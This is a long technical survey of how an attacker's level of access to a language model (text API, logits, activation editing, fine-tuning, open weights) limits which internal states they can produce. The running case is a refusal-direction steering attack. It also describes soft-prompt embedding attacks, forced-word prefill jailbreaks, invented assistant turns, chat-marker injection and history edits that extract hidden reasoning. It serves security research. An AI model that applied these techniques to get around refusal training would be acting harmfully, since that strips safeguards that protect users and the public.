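# Attacker access to a language model and the internal states each level can produce

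## What internal states are and what different attackers can change

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. To make a prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers in a series of layers. These numbers are its internal states, or activations. Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and testers check whether the models can be made to comply anyway. Most testers do this by writing prompts designed to get around the refusals. A tester who runs the model on their own machine can also edit the activations directly, without changing the text, and can often make the model misbehave this way with very little effort.

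A model has an internal-state vulnerability if it behaves badly once somebody has put it into a particular internal state. Researchers disagree about how much it matters to find such a vulnerability. It could be serious in one deployment and minor in another, depending on who else could produce the same state, and how. Someone chatting on a company's website cannot edit the model's activations directly, while someone who has downloaded its weights (the billions of numbers set by training) can do so with a few lines of code. Other people have an intermediate level of access, such as customers who pay a provider to retrain a copy of the model on their own data.

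### From text to the next token

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) learned for that token during training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually dozens.

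*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stack in terms of the residual stream, a vector at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output to it. Layers pass information to one another only through this vector, and what one layer adds stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it. The vector may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

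Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at position $i$ it takes in the residual stream at positions 1 to $i$, never at later ones. The second part, a small network that goes by the name of MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the whole computation in a few lines, where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at that position at the start of layer $l$:

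$$x_i^{(1)} = \mathrm{Embed}(t_i)$$

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

$$\mathrm{logits}_i = \mathrm{Unembed}\big(x_i^{(L+1)}\big), \qquad y_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{logits}_i)$$

These lines leave out how real models encode the order of the tokens and rescale the vectors between steps. After the last layer $L$, the unembedding step turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks the next token from the probabilities at the final position, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

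An internal state is the vector $x_i^{(l)}$ at one layer and position. Llama-3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta whose 8 billion weights anyone can download, has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. For a 20-token request, the model therefore computes 640 vectors, or about 2.6 million numbers, before it produces a word.

The weights and the text together determine all of these activations. Randomness enters only when the program picks the next token. A person who controls only the text therefore chooses the activations indirectly, by choosing tokens. In a chat product, they don't choose all the tokens, because the software wraps each message in a chat template, a frame of special marker tokens, and the provider often puts its own instructions first. Arditi and colleagues concentrate on the markers directly after the user's message, where the model has processed the whole request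 but has not started its answer. A user can influence the activations at those positions but can't choose the tokens there.

### Steering, soft prompts and fine-tuning

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while the model runs. The weights stay as they were, and the effect disappears as soon as the tester stops adding the vector. In symbols, with $v$ for the vector and $\lambda$ for a number that sets the strength:

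$$x_i^{(l)} \leftarrow x_i^{(l)} + \lambda v$$

A tester typically does this at one layer and at every token position, and the change affects all later layers. A negative $\lambda$ shifts the activations in the opposite direction.

A soft prompt is a sequence of freely chosen embedding vectors given to the model in place of the embeddings of real tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, start from an ordinary request and repeatedly adjust all its embeddings at once to make a compliant answer more likely. The resulting vectors don't correspond to any words, so nobody could type them into a chat window.

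Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. It changes the model's weights, and therefore the activations that every later text produces. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies the data, and the provider trains a copy of the model for that customer without releasing the weights.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) classify all three as tampering attacks, which change activations or weights rather than only the input text. They also count perturbing the embeddings as tampering. That seems right because a text-only interface offers no way to set embeddings, even though they are the part of the model closest to the input.

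### The running case

Arditi and colleagues studied how chat models represent the decision to refuse, using 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama-3 8B Instruct. They ran a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones through each model, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector points roughly from complying towards refusing. Adding it makes a model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it makes the model stop refusing.

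A tester adds the refusal vector, with a negative strength, to the activations of a safety-trained chat model with 8 billion parameters. The model now answers harmful requests that it previously refused. For whom is this a vulnerability?

In November 2026, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* used the same procedure as a routine check on the newer Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares separate vectors for 11 sets of refusals and finds that they point in different directions. The vectors for refusals on safety grounds lie close to one another, and further from those for refusals where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Yet steering with any of these vectors produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. Speaking of a single refusal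 vector is therefore a simplification, but it matters little here because the tester needs only one vector that works.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's failure under steering or tampering is evidence of a risk from ordinary users. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that failure under steering shows the model is sensitive to internal disturbances, but is not evidence of a risk from ordinary users unless those users can modify activations. Che and colleagues argue that testers should push a model harder than its users can, partly because a tampering attack may warn of text attacks that nobody has discovered yet. They borrow this rule from safety engineering, where a building has to withstand several times its expected load. The two positions could both be right, because Mishra and colleagues describe what a steering result logically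 implies, while Che and colleagues expect that failures under tampering and under text attacks tend to occur in the same models.

### Reachable states and findable states

To ask who could produce the tester's state, it helps to fix a model and a layer and give each kind of attacker a set. For an access level $A$, let the reachable set $R_A$ be the set of all activations at that layer that an attacker with access $A$ could produce, however hard they are to find. For someone who only sends text,

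$$R_{\text{text}} = \big\{\, x_i^{(l)}(s) \;:\; s \in S,\ 1 \le i \le |s| \,\big\}$$

where $S$ contains every token sequence that the attacker can get the model to process, $|s|$ is the length of the sequence $s$, and $x_i^{(l)}(s)$ is the activation that $s$ produces at position $i$.

A model's vocabulary is finite, and so is its context window, the longest text it accepts. $S$ and $R_{\text{text}}$ are therefore finite too, and $R_{\text{text}}$ is a set of separate points in a continuous space of, say, 4,096 dimensions. Mishra and colleagues call everything between these points holes, and they prove, under assumptions about how the model got its weights, that steering almost surely lands in one. $S$ is still very large. Che and colleagues note that 20-token strings vastly outnumber the particles in the known universe. Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{102}$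 such strings.

The reachable set of an attacker who can overwrite the activations at the chosen layer is the whole space, up to rounding in the computer's number format. An attacker who can only add one fixed vector, at a strength of their choosing, falls between this and text access. They can reach a straight line in the vector's direction through each point that text can reach. Fine-tuning is harder to fit into this comparison because the same text gives different activations under different weights. It also changes the layers above, so the same vector may no longer lead to the same behaviour. Whether a given vector lies in $R_A$ is therefore less informative for a fine-tuning attacker than for the others.

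The tester in the running case shifts the activations at every position of the text, so an attacker who wants to reproduce that run exactly has to match a vector at every position, which is much harder than matching one. But attackers seldom need to reproduce it exactly, because they want the harmful answer, and a quite different state may produce it. So if the tester's state lies outside $R_{\text{text}}$, text attackers can't produce that state, but the model may still be vulnerable to them.

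Reachability also leaves out the effort of finding a prompt. A prompt that exists among $10^{102}$ candidates is of no use to an attacker who can't find it. The findable set $F_A$ is the part of $R_A$ that an attacker can locate with realistic time, queries and information. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction by splitting a threat model (a statement of what an attacker can do) into system access and a computing budget, counted in model evaluations. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit how much the attacker may alter the picture, so that a person wouldn't notice the change. Jain and colleagues argue that such a limit makes little sense for chat models, because no human checks their inputs, and that the context window is too long to constrain attackers in practice.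 The practical constraint is computation. Their own experiments allow 513,000 model evaluations, spread over two models, and they estimate that the text attacks of the time took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images.

So although $R_{\text{text}}$ never changes for a fixed model and interface, the findable set $F_{\text{text}}$ grows whenever somebody invents a better search method or computing gets cheaper. A conclusion that attackers can't find a certain state is only reliable until one of those things happens.

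Distinguishing the reachable set from the findable set also helps separate read access from write access, which people often conflate. Read access means seeing logits, activations or gradients (which show how a small change to each number in the model would change the result) without being able to alter anything. An attacker who gains read access can still send only the same strings to the same model, so the reachable set doesn't change. The findable set grows because the attacker can search better. Write access means setting or altering something inside the model, such as embeddings, activations or weights, which enlarges the reachable set.

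### Levels of access

Security researchers usually classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study the outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access as full access to the system, including the right to fine-tune it. It adds a "de facto white-box" level for people who can run any process they like on a model but can't copy its weights. *Towards Reverse Engineering of Language Models* (Ti, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sorts access by what an outsider can observe. An outsider typically sees only the text on a chat website, intermediate information such as probabilities through an API (the interface through which other programs send text to a model and get replies), and the parameters of an open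 model.

Neither scheme quite fits the running case. The scheme from Ti and colleagues doesn't cover what an attacker can change, and Casper and colleagues use "grey-box access" for everything from seeing a few probabilities to seeing the activations. A table for internal states has to list what an attacker can read separately from what they can change.

| Access level | What the attacker reads | What the attacker writes | Typical deployment |
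|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only API | The model's answers | Input text, inside the provider's template | Chat website or app; API for a model that returns no probabilities |
| Text API that returns logits | The answers, plus scores for the likeliest tokens | Input text; with some providers, also a bias on the output scores | Developer API |
| Activation reading | The answers, plus activations at some or all layers | Input text | Secured research interface for outside auditors |
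| Embedding or activation writing | Usually activations, often gradients too | Soft prompts, or activations at chosen layers | Model on a machine that the attacker controls; audit interface that permits interventions |
| Fine-tuning service | The answers of the retrained copy | Input text and training data, and through the data the weights | Provider that trains copies for customers |
| Open or stolen weights | Everything | Everything | Downloadable model such as Llama or Qwen; leaked weights |

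The boundary between the top two rows is a matter of degree. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) describes it by the number $m$ of top tokens whose probabilities the caller sees. At $m=0$ the caller sees only text, and at the maximum they see probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Common APIs stop at 20. These interfaces return log probabilities, which differ from the logits by a constant within one position. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) surveyed 14 large vendors and found that 13 had built endpoints capable of returning such scores and 8 did return them.

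Newer models may expose less information. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's text interfaces, still lists an option for log probabilities but warns that support differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support the option at all. That is thin evidence, but it fits the warning, so the same person can belong in different rows for two models from the same company.

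The same reference page lists a limited form of write access. A caller may add a bias from −100 to 100 to any token's logit before the program picks the next token, and the extreme values ban or force that token. The bias doesn't change the activations at that position, but the model then processes a forced token as part of its own answer, where an ordinary chat user can't put anything. In the notation above, the option adds sequences to $S$, so it enlarges $R_{\text{text}}$ slightly without giving anyone access to the inside of the model.

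Companies rarely sell the ability to write activations. Schwinn and colleagues point out that commercial interfaces usually require natural language, so an embedding attack needs an open model. The attacker in *Activation Surgery* (2026) likewise has access to the weights and the machine that runs the model. This attacker reads the internal states as the model computes them and overwrites selected ones before the next layer runs, without changing the weights. The paper assumes that the attacker lacks the training data and computing power needed for fine-tuning. The fourth row of the table therefore mostly describes what a person chooses to do with an open model. It becomes a separate level of access when an outsider gets into the software that serves a closed model, or when a provider lets auditors change activations without giving them the weights.

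Access through fine-tuning services is shrinking, at least at one major provider. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will also be unable to start new training jobs. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

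The access levels in the table are only partly ordered. Everyone can send text, and whoever holds the weights can do whatever the others can, but the levels in between don't always include one another. A fine-tuning customer can change the weights but gets back only text, while an auditor who can read activations sees inside the model but can't change anything in it, so neither has more access than the other. Even two forms of reading can be unordered, since activations from a middle layer don't yield the logits unless one also has the layers above. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an attacker by a set of separate flags that can be combined in any way, including one for seeing the model, one for tampering with its inputs when it answers, and one for tampering with its inputs when it learns.

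The tester in the running case belongs in the bottom row of the table and uses the power described in the fourth row. The question "for whom?" is easy to answer for anyone else in the bottom row, because they can repeat the edit on their own copy of the model. They may not need to, though, since Jain and colleagues remark that an attacker with the weights could fine-tune the refusals away and would then need no clever attack. For everyone higher in the table, the question is open. It depends on whether their reachable set contains the tester's state or another that is just as harmful, and on whether they could ever find it.

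## Establishing which states text prompts can produce

The reachable set of an attacker who only sends text is finite, and its size has a simple upper bound. If the vocabulary $V$ contains $|V|$ tokens and the context window holds $K$ of them, the number of possible prompts is at most

$$|S| \le \sum_{n=1}^{K} |V|^n$$

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a context window of 131,072 tokens, so the sum has about 670,000 digits. Each prompt adds at most one new state at a given layer, because the activation at position $i$ depends only on the first $i$ tokens, which are themselves a prompt already included in the sum. The reachable set $R_{\text{text}}$ therefore has at most $|S|$ members.

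In exact arithmetic, text prompts reach so few points that they miss almost all of the activation space. But the tester's state in the running case is a natural activation plus a vector the tester computed from other natural activations. It might therefore coincide with a reachable state for some systematic reason, and ruling that out requires a proof about transformers.

### Different prompts produce different states

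The proof builds on an earlier result about ordinary, unsteered activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that in a randomly initialised model, any two different prompts produce different activations at their last positions with probability one.

For a fixed text, a transformer is a real-analytic function of its weights $\theta$, which means that around every point it equals its Taylor series. Each component has this property. Embeddings and matrix multiplications are polynomials, attention uses exponentials, and the step that rescales the vectors uses the reciprocal square root of a number that is never zero. Sums, products, quotients and compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so the whole model is real-analytic.

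Now take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, and write $x(s;\theta)$ for the activation at the last position of $s$. The squared distance between the two activations is

$$h(\theta) = \lVert x(s;\theta) - x(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. So a single choice of weights with $h(\theta) > 0$ is enough to show that collisions are confined to such a set. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such weights by hand. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off all the layers, so that the activation is just the last token's embedding plus a code for its position. If the prompts differ only in earlier tokens, they set one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and copy that token's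 information to the end.

Developers draw a model's initial weights from a continuous distribution, so the weights start outside the collision set with probability one. Training could still push them into it. One step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$ and training loss $\mathcal{L}$, is the map

$$\phi(\theta) = \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

This map is real-analytic too, and so is its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it stretches or shrinks small volumes. The determinant isn't zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. A training step therefore can't flatten a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none, and the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of steps. This holds for any choice of training batches, even a malicious one, and for all pairs of prompts at once, because there are only finitely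 many pairs. The new result is that training preserves injectivity, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) had already proved for freshly initialised transformers, ignoring the limited precision of computer numbers.

Nikolaou and colleagues check the activation functions in modern language models and find that all of them are real-analytic, as the theorem requires. The theorem covers plain gradient descent and its mini-batch versions, but developers mostly use more elaborate optimisers such as Adam. One can also build a model that violates the conclusion, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The biggest gap between the theorem and real models is rounding. A computer stores weights with a limited number of digits, so only finitely many settings of the weights can occur. A finite set has measure zero, and the theorem allows exceptions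 on sets of measure zero, so strictly speaking it guarantees nothing about any model that anyone has run.

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code, and compared the last-position activations of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons, in models including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They counted any distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B they also took the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits didn't produce collisions either, and in Mistral-7B it moved the closest pair further apart, from 1.136 to 2.692 at 8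 bits and 1.748 at 4 bits.

These tests suggest that accidental collisions between ordinary prompts are very unlikely. They provide little evidence about prompts in general, because 343 billion pairs is a tiny fraction of all possible pairs.

### Steered states almost surely have no prompt

Injectivity means that no two prompts produce the same state. In the running case, the question is instead whether any prompt produces the tester's state. Mishra and colleagues answer it by reusing the injectivity proof, replacing one of the natural activations with a steered one.

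For a tester who steers at a single layer, the condition for a match is simple. The layers below are untouched, so the steered activation at position $i$ of prompt $s$ is the natural one plus $\lambda v$. It coincides with the natural activation at position $k$ of some other prompt $s'$ only if

$$x_k(s';\theta) - x_i(s;\theta) = \lambda v$$

In other words, the scaled steering vector must exactly equal the difference between two natural activations. Mishra and colleagues use a more general formula in which earlier steered activations also influence later ones, but the proof has the same form.

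Suppose first that the tester draws $v$ at random from a continuous distribution. There are only finitely many differences between natural activations, so with probability one $v$ equals none of them.

Vectors for suppressing refusals are computed from prompts, not drawn at random. The usual one, like the refusal vector in the running case, is the difference between the average activations over two sets of prompts. This vector depends on the weights, so one can't treat it as independent of the activations that prompts can produce. For example, if each set contained a single prompt, $a$ and $b$, the vector would be $x(a)-x(b)$, and adding it to the activation of $b$ would give exactly the activation of $a$. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set. Mishra and colleagues then construct weights for which the steered and natural activations differ, so by the real-analytic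 argument, a match has probability zero.

Their construction also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. They consider both assumptions true of all practical prompt sets. Prompts for chat models break the second, because the chat template puts the same markers at the start and end of each prompt. This gap looks repairable, because the proof needs only one setting of the weights at which the two activations differ. Shared closing markers can make such a setting easier to find, since their contributions to the two averages cancel.

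An adversary could also force a match at one position by setting $\lambda v$ equal to the difference between two natural activations. But if the adversary adds the same vector at the next position, the steered activation almost surely differs from the one that $s'$ produces there, because a match would require the two prompts' activations to differ by exactly $\lambda v$ again. Matching a whole run would require the same difference at every position.

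The last result, that steering takes a model outside $R_{\text{text}}$ at least in exact arithmetic, depends on using one fixed vector throughout. A tester who can overwrite each position separately could instead copy in all the activations of another real prompt, and those states are in $R_{\text{text}}$ by definition.

### Why an exact mismatch proves little by itself

The theorems concern exact equality, which almost any disturbance destroys. If random noise of about a billionth is added to each entry of a natural activation, no prompt produces the result, for the same reason that no prompt produces a randomly steered state. The model's answer would almost certainly be the same, though. Showing that no prompt exactly produces a state therefore doesn't distinguish a steering vector that switches off refusals from noise that doesn't change the answer.

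Computers that process several prompts together as a batch can produce slightly different activations from those they compute for a single prompt. When Mishra and colleagues used batches in their experiments, even unsteered activations no longer matched their own prompts exactly, so the researchers accepted a match when the closest token was about ten times closer than the next closest. Providers routinely process customers' requests in batches. Taken literally, the exact criterion would therefore imply that some of the states on their servers could not be produced by the customers who sent the prompts.

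A more useful question is how close a text prompt can come. Write $G$ for everything the model computes above the chosen layer, from the activations there to the logits. $G$ is continuous, so for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a distance $\delta$ such that

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert < \delta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \lVert G(x) - G(\hat{x}) \rVert < \varepsilon$$

Let $\hat{x}$ be the tester's steered activations at all positions and $x$ those of a text prompt. If no logit differs by more than $\varepsilon$ between the two, and the highest logit leads the next by more than $2\varepsilon$, a program that always picks the most likely token will pick the same one in both cases. That would be enough for an attacker. The theorems guarantee only that the distance from the tester's states to the nearest reachable ones is greater than zero, so it could be $10^{-9}$ or $10$. Mishra and colleagues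 list closeness among the questions for future work. They searched for a matching prompt without success, but a failed search doesn't establish how close a prompt can get.

An attacker may also get the same behaviour from a different state. Mishra and colleagues forced the model's reply to begin with one ordinary word that usually opens a helpful answer. On 572 harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8% without an attack, 92.8% with the forced word and 99.0% under steering. A reply counted as compliant if it lacked stock refusal phrases, so the figures measure non-refusal rather than useful harmful content. The forced word affects only the reply, while steering also changes the activations of the request, so the two attacks must reach similar compliance rates through different sequences of states.

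In the same experiment, the distinction did matter for a version of Llama-3-8B that had undergone latent adversarial training, in which developers train a model to behave well while an adversary perturbs its activations. The forced word never worked on this model, but steering worked in 91.0% of cases. This is some evidence that a steering result can overstate what a weaker attacker could do. However, the evidence comes from one text attack on one model, and a better prompt might have succeeded.

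The theorems show that the existence of the tester's state doesn't guarantee that some prompt can produce it, but this doesn't mean that customers who can only send text are harmless.

### Counting states with 16-bit numbers

The theorems assume real numbers, while models usually run on 16-bit numbers. Mishra and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover rounding, though their experiments gave similar results on a Llama model compressed to 4 bits. With rounding, the activation space is also finite, so one can compare its size with the number of prompts.

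Each activation in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 2,048 entries. At 16 bits each, there are at most

$$2^{2048 \times 16} = 2^{32768}$$

different vectors at one position. One token drawn from 128,256 carries $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 16.97$ bits, so prompts of $n$ tokens number about $2^{16.97n}$. The two quantities are equal at

$$n \approx \frac{32768}{16.97} \approx 1{,}930$$

There are as many prompts of about 1,930 tokens, a few pages of text, as there are vectors the model could hold at one position. Counting alone therefore can't rule out that some prompt of that length produces a given vector. It doesn't show that one does either, since the prompts may produce only vectors in a small part of the space.

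Prompts slightly longer than this outnumber the vectors, so at least two of them must share a state, even if nobody has found such a pair. Exact injectivity therefore fails on a real machine for long enough prompts, although the theorem can still hold for an ideal one. Rounding also weakens the noise example. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 discards changes smaller than about 0.2% of an entry, so very small noise may leave the activation unchanged.

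Matching several positions is a different matter. A sequence of $m$ activations can take up to $2^{32768m}$ values, while a full context of 131,072 tokens allows only about

$$2^{16.97 \times 131{,}072} \approx 2^{2{,}224{,}000}$$

prompts. Dividing the exponents gives 67.9. From 68 positions on, there are too few prompts to cover all possible sequences of states, and each further position multiplies the shortfall by $2^{32768}$. A tester who steers throughout a reply of a few hundred tokens is far beyond this limit. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct the limit comes much sooner. Its vectors are twice as wide and its context window holds only 8,192 tokens, so the prompts already fall short at three positions.

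These numbers describe coverage of the whole space, so a text prompt could still produce a particular steered sequence. The count also includes many bit patterns that no model would ever compute. The comparison shows where counting no longer rules out full coverage, but it doesn't measure how likely a prompt is to match a given steered sequence.

A text prompt cannot exactly reproduce an entire run in which a tester steers at every position. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so it has at most 128,256 possible values. In a chat product, the template normally fixes that token, which leaves one value. Steering moves the activation away from that value, and no user message can do the same, because later text doesn't affect the first position. An attacker can at best try to match the later positions, and even then the layers above still take in information from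 the mismatched beginning through attention.

### What an API customer can put into the context

The count so far includes every possible sequence of tokens. Someone who uses a model through an API can produce fewer of them. If the API accepts text, a tokenizer converts it into tokens by fixed rules, and no text produces many of the possible sequences. For example, a word that has its own token won't normally be split into two halves, even if both halves are in the vocabulary.

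Providers also reserve some tokens for the chat template, 256 of the 128,256 in the Llama 3 family. Denying attackers these tokens reduces the information per token by only about 0.003 bits, but it rules out some unusually powerful prompts. The reserved tokens include markers that show whose turn it is. Testers using *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours for trying out auditing methods, can append the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model then writes the next message as though it were the user. A customer who could insert such markers into a message could end their own turn and begin the model's. Providers can prevent this by processing anything that looks like a marker as ordinary text.

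Prefilling, by contrast, gives the customer more control. The customer supplies the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. This is how an attacker would carry out the forced-word attack through an API. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences against prefilling attacks, places the start of the request at position 0, a marker for the assistant's role at $a$, and the start of the reply at $p$, with $0 < a < p$. A prefill of $k$ tokens fills positions $p$ to $p+k-1$, and the model chooses the tokens from $p+k$ onwards. The customer can therefore control text on both sides of the template's markers, but still not the markers themselves.

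In principle the model could have written the same opening unprompted. If the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, the chance that it produces the prefill $y_p,\dots,y_{p+k-1}$ by itself is

$$\prod_{t=p}^{p+k-1} P_M(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the product of the tokens' probabilities is positive, but sampling three tokens with a probability of one in a thousand each would take about a billion attempts. Prefilling therefore mostly makes already reachable states easier to find when an interface permits random draws from the full vocabulary. It adds states that the customer couldn't otherwise reach if the interface discards unlikely tokens.

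Anthropic used to recommend prefilling as a way to skip preambles or enforce an output format, in a guide called *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. In November 2025, *Spilling the Beans*, a study of training models to report their hidden objectives, could use prefilled replies on Claude but not on OpenAI's models, because only Anthropic's interface supported them.

Anthropic has since withdrawn the option from its newer models. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the AI agent software company Agno, dates the change to Claude 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that prefills either model's reply returns an error. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026), published in September, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepted prefills in its tests,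 while Google's Gemini 3 did not. The evidence for OpenAI is less formal and comes from a thread on the company's developer forum, *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*. A user there explains that the interface always opens a new assistant message and doesn't continue a partial one. The customer who started the thread wanted to force particular tokens in the middle of a reply, and points out that this requires both a bias on the output scores and the ability to continue a reply. A bias alone applies at every step, so one strong enough to force a word once would force it repeatedly.

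Anthropic's newest models therefore don't let customers write the start of a reply, and as far as this evidence goes, neither do the newest models from OpenAI and Google. Anyone who runs an open model can still do it. If the model reasons before it answers, the prefill may end up in the reasoning instead of the answer. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that the tokenizers of recent models automatically insert the marker that opens the reasoning, so the attacker's words come directly after it.

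Customers of closed models can still invent earlier turns of a conversation. Anthropic's interface accepts a list of messages, including ones in the assistant's role. OpenAI presumes that messages in that role are the model's own earlier output, according to the *Cancel a response* page of its interface reference. A customer can therefore show the model a conversation in which it has already complied several times. *Spilling the Beans* treats such invented turns as a weaker attack than a prefilled reply. They let the customer choose tokens in the assistant's earlier turns, but the model still generates the current reply.

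Anthropic has also restricted this, but for a different reason. Its models return an encrypted record of their reasoning, which customers send back with each new message. Some customers edited the part of the conversation that preceded a record to get the model to print the hidden reasoning, which they could use to train a competing model. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now returns an error if anything before the record has changed. The rule applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models. Customers can still edit the history if they let the interface drop the affected records, so the rule prevents only sequences that combine genuine reasoning with an altered history.

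### The difficulty of deciding whether a prompt exists

Suppose that the tester gives up on matching states and asks only whether some prompt makes the model produce a certain answer. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, examine how hard that question is. ("Hard prompt" is the usual term for a prompt made of real tokens, as opposed to a soft prompt.) They start from a transformer $\mathcal{F}$ and a task, which is a list of $N$ queries $x_j$ with desired answers $y_j$. A single prompt $P$ goes in front of every query, and it succeeds if the average negative log-probability of the answers is at most some threshold $\alpha$:

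$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \pi_{\mathcal{F}}\big(y_j \mid P \oplus x_j\big) \le \alpha$$

where $\pi_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the probability that the transformer gives to an answer and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The prompt may be no longer than a fixed polynomial in the length of the longest answer.

Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete. A proposed prompt can be checked quickly by running the model, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and a method that did would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems. The proof converts any 3-SAT formula, a standard type of logical formula, into a transformer and a task for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The result holds even for a task with one query and one answer, and also when the model always picks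 its most likely token.

NP-completeness gives defenders limited reassurance because it concerns the worst case, and the transformers in the proof are built to encode logical puzzles. Many trained models are easy to attack. The proof also requires one specific answer, while an attacker will accept any of many harmful replies. A fixed model with a fixed context window has a finite number of possible prompts, so the theory, which deals with growing problem sizes, doesn't strictly apply to it.

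The result probably matters more to someone who wants to show that a model is safe. Finding one attack prompt is enough to prove that one exists, but a defender who wants to prove that there are none would have to rule out every candidate. If NP differs from its complement, co-NP, as complexity theorists widely believe, then in some cases there is no short proof that an attack prompt doesn't exist. Even a long search that finds no such prompt doesn't prove that none exists, unless it covered every candidate.

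Yu and colleagues also find limits on what text prompts can do. For certain sets of queries and a certain threshold, no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers by changing a prompt of polynomial length. They construct two queries for which the model's outputs grow more alike as the shared prompt gets longer, so a long prompt can't produce both desired answers if they differ. Short prompts can't produce every pair of answers either. Answers can be of any length, and there are more long answers than short prompts, so for every transformer and query there is some long answer that no short prompt can produce.

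This counting limit doesn't apply to soft prompts, because their entries can vary continuously. Earlier research showed that soft prompts can make a transformer reproduce any finite set of answers, but Yu and colleagues point out that those results also allow changes to the embedding layer, whereas theirs keep the whole model fixed. Yu and colleagues' limit on several queries applies when one prompt has to serve all of them. It could hinder an attacker who wants a universal prompt to paste in front of any request, but it doesn't affect an attacker who writes a new prompt for each request.

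## Searching for a prompt that comes close to a given state

Almost surely, no prompt produces a steered state exactly, so a tester has to search for the prompt that comes closest, measure how close it is, and check whether it also changes the model's behaviour. The most dependable search method so far recovers a prompt one token at a time.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their injectivity result into an algorithm, SIPIT, which reconstructs a prompt from the activations it produced. Running it requires the model and the activations at every position of one layer. Later tokens don't affect earlier activations, so the algorithm can work from left to right. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position.

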